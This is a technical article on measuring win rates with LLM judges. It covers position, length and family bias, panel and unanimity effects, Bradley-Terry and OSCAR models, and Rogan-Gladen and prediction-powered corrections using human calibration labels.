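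| Author of the animation | Opus 5.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge | GPT-6 Astra as judge | GPT-6.1 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 964 | 955 | 934 | 932 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 883 | 883 | 875 | 838 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,102 | 1,079 | 1,125 | 1,157 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,050 | 1,084 | 1,066 | 1,073 |

Every judge ranked both GPT models above both Claude models, so family preference did not decide that order, but it did change the size of the lead. The GPT models led by an average of about 158 Elo points with the Claude judges and 210 with the GPT judges, equivalent to GPT win rates of 71% and 77%.

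Park and colleagues estimate that judges favor their own family by up to about 50 Elo points. A 50-point advantage would raise a model's win rate against an equal from 50% to 57%. That was too little to close the gaps between families here, but it would be enough to decide a close contest. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for self-preference barely changes rankings, which fits this pattern because they ranked models of widely varying ability.

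The judges agreed less on single pairs than their ratings suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 preferred the same animation as the two GPT judges on 67.5% and 70.0% of pairs, and as Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 69.2%, so it shows no sign of agreeing more with its own model family. The two GPT judges, however, agreed with each other on 84.2% of pairs, far more than any other two judges.

### What a panel can fix

Averaging several judges dilutes each one's preferences. If one of four equally weighted judges favours its own model family by 6.7 points, the panel's average moves by only about 1.7. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed such panels. According to the summary of that paper in *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun et al., 2026), a varied panel of smaller models could outperform one large judge and reduce bias towards a judge's own family.

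Qian and colleagues' own results are more modest. They had eight small open models compare news article summaries, then measured how well each ranking matched human scores, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Judge or panel | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Weakest single judge (Llama-3.2-3B) | 15.7 |
| Average of the eight single judges | 38.6 |
| All eight, equally weighted | 49.4 |
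| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B) | 50.4 |
| All eight, weighted by estimated reliability | 50.5 |

The equal panel did much better than a typical member but slightly worse than the best one. It is still useful because an evaluator without human labels does not know which judge is best. Comparing judges on more than one measure also matters, because Gemma-2-9B was the best single judge here but had the largest self-preference in the AlpacaEval table above.

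A panel of judge models cannot remove a bias that most of them share. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which gives more weight to consistent judges, would still favor longer answers if most judges did. When judges disagree, nobody can tell without human labels whether the majority is biased or the minority is mistaken.

Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right on 89.6%. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right on only 80%, so the two extra judges add cost but no accuracy. If every available judge is wrong on the same 10% of pairs, no panel can exceed 90%, however large it is.

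A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth, where r is the average correlation between them:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.44 are worth about two independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) addresses this problem. The high agreement between the two GPT judges in CodeHOI may reflect correlated errors, although two judges can also agree because both are right.

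The choice of judges also affects the outcomes of individual pairs. In *Who Judges Matters*, panels with one judge from the same model family as one of the two candidates gave a different outcome from the balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs. Using Gemma alone changed the outcome on 58.3% of pairs, mostly because of its position bias rather than favouritism. Some of these changes could cancel out in a win rate, but they would all matter to someone using individual verdicts.

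### Unanimity is another filter

Keeping only the pairs on which every judge names the same winner in both orders removes verdicts that depend on one judge's favouritism, but it also makes the selection stricter. The share of pairs discarded is at least as high as the least consistent judge's inconsistency share, and usually higher.

In CodeHOI, no judge reversed its preference on more than 20% of the pairs. But Opus and Astra agreed on only 67.5% of them, so all four judges can have picked the same winner on at most that share. Keeping only unanimous verdicts would therefore discard at least 32.5% of the pairs and multiply any win rate's margin above 50% by at least 1.48, compared with 1.25 when using the least consistent judge alone.

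With less consistent judges, requiring all of them to be consistent and agree may leave almost no pairs. If the four judges in *Who Judges Matters* had contradicted themselves independently, all four would have been consistent on only 3% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, because judges tend to contradict themselves on the same close pairs, but it can't exceed 21.2%, the share on which Gemma was consistent. Some of the remaining pairs would also be dropped because the judges would disagree about the winner.

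Requiring unanimous verdicts also magnifies the exaggeration that a single noisy judge already causes. Suppose every call independently picks model A with probability 60%, regardless of the order of the responses.

| Rule | Pairs kept | A's win rate on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 100% | 60.0% |
| One judge, same winner in both orders | 52% | 69.2% |
| Two judges, same winner in all four calls | 16% | 83.5% |
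| Three judges, same winner in all six calls | 5% | 91.9% |

The answers and the judges' preferences are the same in every row, but discarding inconsistent verdicts raises the win rate from 60% to 92% by removing 95% of the pairs.

Averaging all six calls would give 60%, with less random error than a single call. If the judges have different preferences, the average may still be wrong, but publishing each judge's rate and share of inconsistent verdicts shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

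## Which statistical corrections recover the win rate?

An evaluator can use the judge's verdicts alone to set limits on the win rate and remove position bias, but not to estimate how often people would prefer model A's answers. Estimating that rate requires human labels on a random sample of all pairs, including the inconsistent ones. Adding a typical judge's verdicts to these labels makes the estimate only modestly more precise.

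### Limits on the win rate

Suppose every consistent verdict is right. If B's answer is better on all the inconsistent pairs, A wins W of the N pairs. If A's answer is better on all of them, A wins W + I. A's win rate must therefore lie between

W/N and (W + I)/N.

With W = 30, L = 10 and I = 60, the limits are 30% and 90%. They differ by f, the inconsistency share. The double-win rate is the lower limit, the half-credit rate is the midpoint, and the consistent-only rate also lies between the limits.

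Wide limits on the win rate are of little use, but narrower ones can settle a comparison. In Lit2Test, the benchmark of research proposals, GPT-5.2 won 424 of 600 comparisons, and another 127 were order-sensitive. Its win rate is 70.7% if all 127 are counted as losses and 91.8% if they are all counted as wins, so it stays ahead in either case.

The limits narrow if we also assume that A's answer is better on 40% to 60% of the 60 inconsistent pairs. A's win rate is then between 54% and 66%. If up to 4 of the 40 consistent verdicts are wrong, the original limits widen to 26% and 94%.

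### Estimating the order effect

A Bradley-Terry model with a position term keeps every verdict and estimates how much the order matters:

log-odds that the judge picks the first answer = s(first) − s(second) + β.

Here s is each model's score and β is the bonus for coming first, which is negative if the judge favours the second answer.

With two models, the evaluator can do this by hand. The log-odds that A wins are s(A) − s(B) + β when A comes first and s(A) − s(B) − β when it comes second, so averaging them cancels β. The noisy judge from earlier would pick A 60% of the time without position bias. With β = 2, it picks A 91.7% of the time when A comes first and 16.9% when A comes second. Averaging the two percentages gives 54.3%, but averaging the two log-odds and converting back to a percentage gives 60%.

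Averaging the log-odds also does well on the judge with a fixed threshold and no randomness, although the model doesn't describe that judge exactly. The true win rate was 59.9%. Averaging the log-odds gives 60.2% with a threshold of 0.5 and 61.2% with a threshold of 1, while half credit gives 58.7% and 56.0%.

Averaging the log-odds gives a fragile estimate when position decides nearly every verdict. With ChatGPT as the judge, for example, Vicuna's win rate is 2.5% in one position and 82.5% in the other, counting ties as losses. The plain average is 42.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 25.8%. The 2.5% represents two wins in 80 questions, and a third win would have raised the log-odds estimate to 30.0%.

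With more than two models, the comparisons must let the fit separate the models' scores from the effect of presentation order. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) gives the exact condition. The comparisons must link all the models, and it is then enough to show one pair in both orders. A loop in which A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A also works, because the score differences cancel and the three log-odds add up to 3β. A leaderboard that makes one judge call per pair in random order can therefore estimate the position bonus, β.

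Averaging the two orders before fitting the model is not equivalent. Suppose that, in log-odds, A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and the judge's position bonus is 2. After averaging, the log-odds are 0.45 for A over B and 0.45 for B over C. A Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.90 for A over C, but the averaged verdicts give 1.05, so no single set of scores fits all three comparisons.

### Ties as a third outcome

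When the judge may call a tie, an evaluator can use a model that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970. If a and b are the strengths of the two models (the exponentials of their scores), the chances of the three outcomes are in the ratio

A wins : B wins : tie = a : b : ν√(ab).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and ties are most likely between equal models.

The scores from this model can mislead when there are only two models to compare, because the fitted ratio a/b is then W/L. If an evaluator enters the 60 inconsistent verdicts from the example as ties, A's lead in score is ln(30/10) = 1.10, the same as if the evaluator had dropped them. The fitted model still gives the correct half-credit rate of 60%, but only if the evaluator calculates it from all three outcomes instead of converting the score directly. With several models, one ν applies to all of them, so the ties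 do affect the scores.

### OSCAR adds length and family

OSCAR, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, extends the position model to several judges and more biases. For judge k, the log-odds of preferring the first answer are

γₖ × (s(first) − s(second)) + position bonusₖ + length effectₖ × L + family effectₖ × F.

As before, γₖ is the judge's sensitivity to quality. L is the log ratio of the two answers' lengths, in standard deviations. F is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The fit finds the values that best predict the recorded verdicts, counting a tie as half a win, with a small penalty on large values. To report a win rate between two models, Liu and colleagues set the three bias terms to zero and use the judges' average sensitivity.

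They fitted the equation to 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. Adding position cut log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14% to 23% on held-out verdicts. Length and family improved the predictions much less. With the other terms the same, Davidson's treatment of ties predicted slightly better than counting each tie as half a win.

On MT-Bench, the version without position ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding position reversed those two, and the order of all six models then matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes. This is encouraging, but the order of the top two was the only mistake to correct.

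In a second test, Liu and colleagues used the models' scores to predict individual human votes. Adding position reduced the log loss from 0.5687 to 0.5604, or about 1.5%. Position explains much of these judges' behavior, but removing its effect brought the scores only slightly closer to people's preferences.

### What the verdicts cannot reveal

A position term can correct for position bias because the same two answers can be judged in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't change fixed features such as length, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a bias towards such a feature therefore can't be separated from the quality of individual answers.

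Suppose a judge prefers a detailed answer to a terse one with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. The detailed answer may be better by 1 with no bias, the two may be equally good with a bias of 1 towards detail, or the terse one may be better by 1 with a bias of 2 towards detail. All three explanations predict the same verdicts in every comparison, including comparisons with other answers. Xu and colleagues tested this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Whatever bias they assumed, the fit stayed the same to four decimal places, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

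Software will still print a "debiased" score, but that score comes from starting assumptions that in effect say longer answers are no better on average. Xu and colleagues built a test where this was true by adding padding at random to sets of 30 factual answers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that were identified from 50% to 82%. Taking a majority vote over the two orders didn't help. On SummEval, a set of real summaries in which people rated longer ones higher, the same correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

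Regressions such as OSCAR and length-controlled AlpacaEval avoid the complete deadlock because they score models rather than single answers, and each model's answers vary in length. They still have to assume that a model's longer answers aren't better than its shorter ones.

Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. An evaluator can write the same content in a terse and a detailed version, so that any preference between them must come from the presentation. Or the evaluator can collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With 10 or more labels, this check never led to a harmful correction being applied in 6,000 trials. However, with 10 labels, it allowed a helpful correction only 34% of the time.

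Self-preference causes a similar problem when all the judges and models come from two families. Liu and colleagues show that evenly matched models and fair judges can then produce the same verdicts as a true 73% win rate hidden by the judges' biases. CodeHOI had this design, and its GPT models led by about 158 Elo points with the Claude judges and 210 with the GPT judges. If neither family is biased against itself, the lead without family bias is between those figures, but the verdicts can't show where. A judge from a third family would help determine it.

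### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A calibration set, in which people label some of the pairs that the judge has compared, supplies the missing information. The simplest correction uses two error rates. Let θ be the share of pairs on which people prefer A, q1 the share of those pairs that the judge also gives to A, and q0 the share of B's pairs that the judge gives to B. The judge's win rate for A, p, then has two parts, correct wins and mistaken ones:

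p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

Suppose p = 0.60, q1 = 0.85 and q0 = 0.75. The corrected win rate is 0.35/0.60 = 58.3%. To check this, suppose people prefer A in 583 of 1,000 pairs. The judge correctly picks A in 85% of those (496) and mistakenly picks A in 25% of the other 417 (104). The total is 600, which matches p = 0.60.

The formula also works with inconsistent verdicts if the evaluator uses the half-credit rate for p and counts each inconsistent verdict as half right when estimating q1 and q0.

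Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and extend it to more than two categories, so human ties can have their own category. Three categories require estimating six error rates instead of two, which takes more labels.

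If a judge errs equally often in both directions, randomly reversing a share r of its verdicts, the formula for the corrected win rate simplifies to (p − r)/(1 − 2r), where p is the measured rate. With r = 14%, a measured 60% becomes 63.9%. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this version to separate random flipping from position bias. Flipping also shrinks the measured position bias, so at the same r, an 18-point difference in accuracy between the two orders implies a real difference of 25 points. An evaluator can estimate r without human labels by repeating identical calls, but the corrected rate then describes the judge's stable preference, not what people prefer.

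### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates. It measures how far the judge's win rate is from the human one on the labelled pairs and subtracts the difference from the judge's win rate on the rest:

corrected rate = judge's rate on unlabelled pairs − (judge's rate − human rate on labelled pairs).

Suppose the judge picks A in 60% of 10,000 unlabelled pairs. On 200 labelled pairs, the judge picks A in 62% and people pick A in 59.5%. The judge overstates A's win rate by 2.5 points, so the corrected rate is 57.5%.

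A tuned version, PPI++, uses only part of the judge's information:

corrected rate = human rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled pairs − judge's rate on labelled pairs).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge's verdicts out of the estimate. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 59.5 + 0.6 × (60 − 62) = 58.3%. The value of λ should be smaller for a weaker judge.

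Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that using the best λ is equivalent, in large samples, to a more intuitive method. The evaluator finds how often people prefer A among the pairs the judge gave to A and among those it gave to B, then weights the two shares by how common each verdict is. With the error rates above, people prefer A on 82.6% of the pairs the judge gave to A and on 21.9% of those it gave to B. Weighting these by 60% and 40% gives 58.3% again.

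### How much does the judge add?

These methods all estimate the same win rate, but their precision differs a lot. The table compares their precision for the example judge, using the variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, with 200 labelled pairs and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Margin of error (95%) | Equivalent human labels |
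|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| Error-rate correction | ±9.2 points | 111 |
| Ordinary PPI | ±6.1 points | 248 |
| Tuned PPI | ±5.5 points | 311 |

The error-rate correction is worse than throwing the judge's verdicts away. Dividing by q0 + q1 − 1, which is 0.6 here, magnifies every error in p, q1 and q0. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect.

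Lee and colleagues tested the error-rate correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on the Arena data, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone.

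By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses must be right more than 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, when the competitors are evenly matched. GPT-4 reached that level of agreement on MT-Bench only after Zheng and colleagues excluded ties and inconsistent verdicts. Judges can meet the requirement on easier tasks, as GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

Tuned PPI has no such threshold because it can give a poor judge almost no weight, but its benefit can still be close to zero. Chen and colleagues used 414 to 494 human votes for each of three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and other models. They treated 10% of the votes as labelled and repeated the calculation on 1,000 random splits. The table gives the width of the 90% intervals.

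| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 27–30 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 35–44 points |
| Error-rate correction | 76–96 points |

In three of the six combinations of judge and match-up, intervals from the raw verdicts of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 never contained the true win rate, so some correction was necessary. These judges were only somewhat better than chance, and their verdicts added no visible precision to a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, which would be about 23 to 26 points wide.

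### Calibration sets from somewhere else

Human labels cost money, so evaluators are tempted to reuse old ones. Each correction is then valid only if a different quantity has stayed the same. Suppose the judge's error rates are as before and the true win rate is 58.3%, but the labels come from an older comparison in which people preferred A 75% of the time.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate |
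|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | The judge's accuracy on A's wins and on A's losses | 58.3% |
| Ordinary PPI | The judge's average error | 65.0% |
| Human win share for each verdict | How often people agree with each verdict | 69.6% |

Only the error-rate correction recovers the win rate, which is Lee and colleagues' main argument for it. Their simulations show the same pattern.

The argument assumes that the judge is equally accurate in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this assumption can fail badly. In one test, Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

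| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, one calibration set for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, one set for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, one set for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one calibration set for both models made a small real lead look like a large, certain deficit. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a Youden's J (q0 + q1 − 1) of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When J is near zero, the judge is close to guessing, and dividing by J can turn a small mismatch into a huge error. Even tuned PPI missed the true value, though it put the right model ahead.

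Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals for both. These figures can reveal a problem with the shared correction, but they can't rule one out. On maths questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were nearly tied.

Fiedler's judges marked single answers, but the problem also affects pairwise comparisons. Judges are less reliable when two answers are close in quality, so error rates from a lopsided match-up won't apply to a close one. In the Arena data, GPT-4o-mini's J was 0.43 for Claude against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 for Claude against Qwen3-235B, although each figure comes from only about 50 labels. The safest calibration set is a random sample of the pairs under evaluation. With such a sample, all the corrections in this section are valid,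 and the more precise ones are better.

### Small samples and high agreement

Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against this. In simulations with numeric scores, for many agreement measures, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk remained with yes-or-no verdicts.

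A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still give a biased win rate, because agreement measures how many mistakes the judge makes, not which model they favour. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good and the judge agrees with people on 95% of pairs, but all its mistakes favour A. Cohen's kappa is 0.90, which counts as almost perfect, yet the judge gives A 55% of the wins. On 2,000 pairs, that is more than four standard errors above 50%.

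Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common significance tests. It does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, because false positives are hard to control below that number. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that the error-rate correction was noticeably biased with only 20 labels.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and people's, is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. With many unlabelled pairs, using the judge in tuned PPI is equivalent to having about 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels. That is about two thirds more labels at a ρ² of 0.4, and a quarter more at 0.2. The judge in the worked example agrees with people on 81% of pairs, but its ρ² is only 0.36.

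### Many models, few human votes

DIAL combines the order-effect model with human calibration to rank many models. It first fits a Bradley-Terry model with a position term to each LLM judge's verdicts. It then uses the resulting scores to identify the ranking that the judges broadly share and the main ways they differ. Finally, it uses a small number of human votes to find the mix of these patterns that best matches people's preferences.

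Ranking 20 models from human votes alone requires estimating 19 score differences. If people's scores follow the judges' shared ranking, the only number left to estimate is how strongly people hold those preferences. This reduces the expected error from limited voting to about a nineteenth of its size.

If people value something that none of the patterns captures, relying on the judges adds an error that more human votes can't remove. DIAL therefore chooses how much weight to give the judges by testing how well each weight predicts human votes held out of the fit. Cai and colleagues report that this gave good rankings with few human labels on three benchmarks, using over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges.

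DIAL helps little in a comparison of only two models, because there is just one score difference to estimate and the judges' patterns can't reduce the number of differences further.

### Correct all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones

An evaluator might drop the inconsistent verdicts before applying one of these corrections. Done properly, this gives the human win rate on the pairs where the judge was consistent, but it can't give the win rate on all pairs because no human labels cover the removed pairs.

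To recover the win rate, the evaluator treats the two-order protocol as having three possible results and has people label a random sample of comparisons from each. The evaluator then averages the human win shares, weighting each by how often that result occurs.

| Result of the two calls | Share of all pairs | People prefer A | Contribution to A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins in both orders | 40% | 80% | 32.0 points |
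| A loses in both orders | 25% | 25% | 6.3 points |
| Inconsistent | 35% | 60% | 21.0 points |

The total is 59.3%. The consistent-only rate is 40/65 = 61.5%, and the half-credit rate is 57.5%.

Correcting after dropping gives 58.8%, which is close to the true win rate only because people's preferences on the inconsistent pairs happen to be similar to those on the other pairs. If people preferred A on 45% of the inconsistent pairs instead of 60%, the true win rate would be 54.0%. The other three figures would not change, because none of them uses a human label from an inconsistent pair.

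Sood (2026) proves the general version of this result in *From Scores to Signs*. Whatever form the judge's reports take, an evaluator can find the average human preference for each possible report, then average those preferences over all the pairs to get the human win rate. Human ties can count as half a win. The proof also covers judges that may call ties, so pairs with a win in one order and a tie in the other can be another class.

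In Sood's data, GPT-4.1-nano scored answers from a baseline and three alternatives, and equal scores counted as ties. Dropping ties would remove 12 of the 14 comparisons with a clone of the baseline but only 2 of the 20 with a deliberately unhelpful system.

The class-weighted method doesn't require knowing why the judge was wrong. If the judge favours long answers or answers from its own model family, the human win shares correct for that bias unless people share it.

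With 200 human labels spread over the three classes in proportion to their size, the margin of error in the example is about 6.1 points, compared with 6.8 for a simple random sample. An evaluator with a smaller budget could label only the inconsistent pairs and accept the judge's consistent verdicts. This would give 40 + 21 = 61.0%, which is too high here because the judge favours A in its consistent verdicts more than people do.

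### Confidence intervals

The two-order protocol makes two calls per pair, but they concern the same two answers, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as two independent observations. When the judge has to pick a winner, the variance of the half-credit rate p is

(p(1 − p) − f/4)/N,

while treating all 2N calls as independent gives p(1 − p)/2N. The mistake can go either way, as two sets of 100 pairs with the same half-credit rate show.

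| W, L, I | Half-credit rate | Correct margin of error | Margin if all 200 calls were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 35, 10 | 60% | ±9.1 points | ±6.8 points |
| 30, 10, 60 | 60% | ±5.9 points | ±6.8 points |

The mistaken interval is too narrow when few verdicts are inconsistent, because the second call mostly repeats the first, and too wide when many are, because the two calls tend to cancel out. The judge in the second row has the narrower interval because position bias keeps pulling its score towards 50%, so the narrow interval doesn't show that the judge is good.

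Verdicts are more dependent on each other in more complicated evaluations, where several judges and repeated runs may use the same prompt. The general solution is to resample prompts. The evaluator draws N prompts at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and includes every verdict for each prompt drawn. The evaluator does this a few thousand times, recalculating the win rate each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If two models are compared with the same baseline, each draw should use the same prompts for both.

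A corrected win rate also depends on which pairs people happened to label. Fiedler therefore resamples the calibration set separately and repeats the whole correction each time. Sood points out that treating the human win shares as exact makes the interval too narrow. Arawjo advises against resampling with fewer than 100 items, where the intervals are often unreliable, and evalstats uses other methods for these smaller sets.

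To measure how much the dependence matters, Liu and colleagues simulated five judges comparing the same answers to each prompt. OSCAR's 95% intervals contained the true win probability 94.4% to 95.2% of the time when the calculation grouped verdicts by prompt, but 82.8% to 84.1% of the time when it treated them as independent. The simulated judges followed OSCAR's own equation, so coverage may be lower with real judges.

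Grouping by prompt doesn't correct a biased estimate. When Liu and colleagues grouped by prompt but left the bias terms out of the model, coverage fell from 55.3% with 1,000 verdicts to 36.3% with 10,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.
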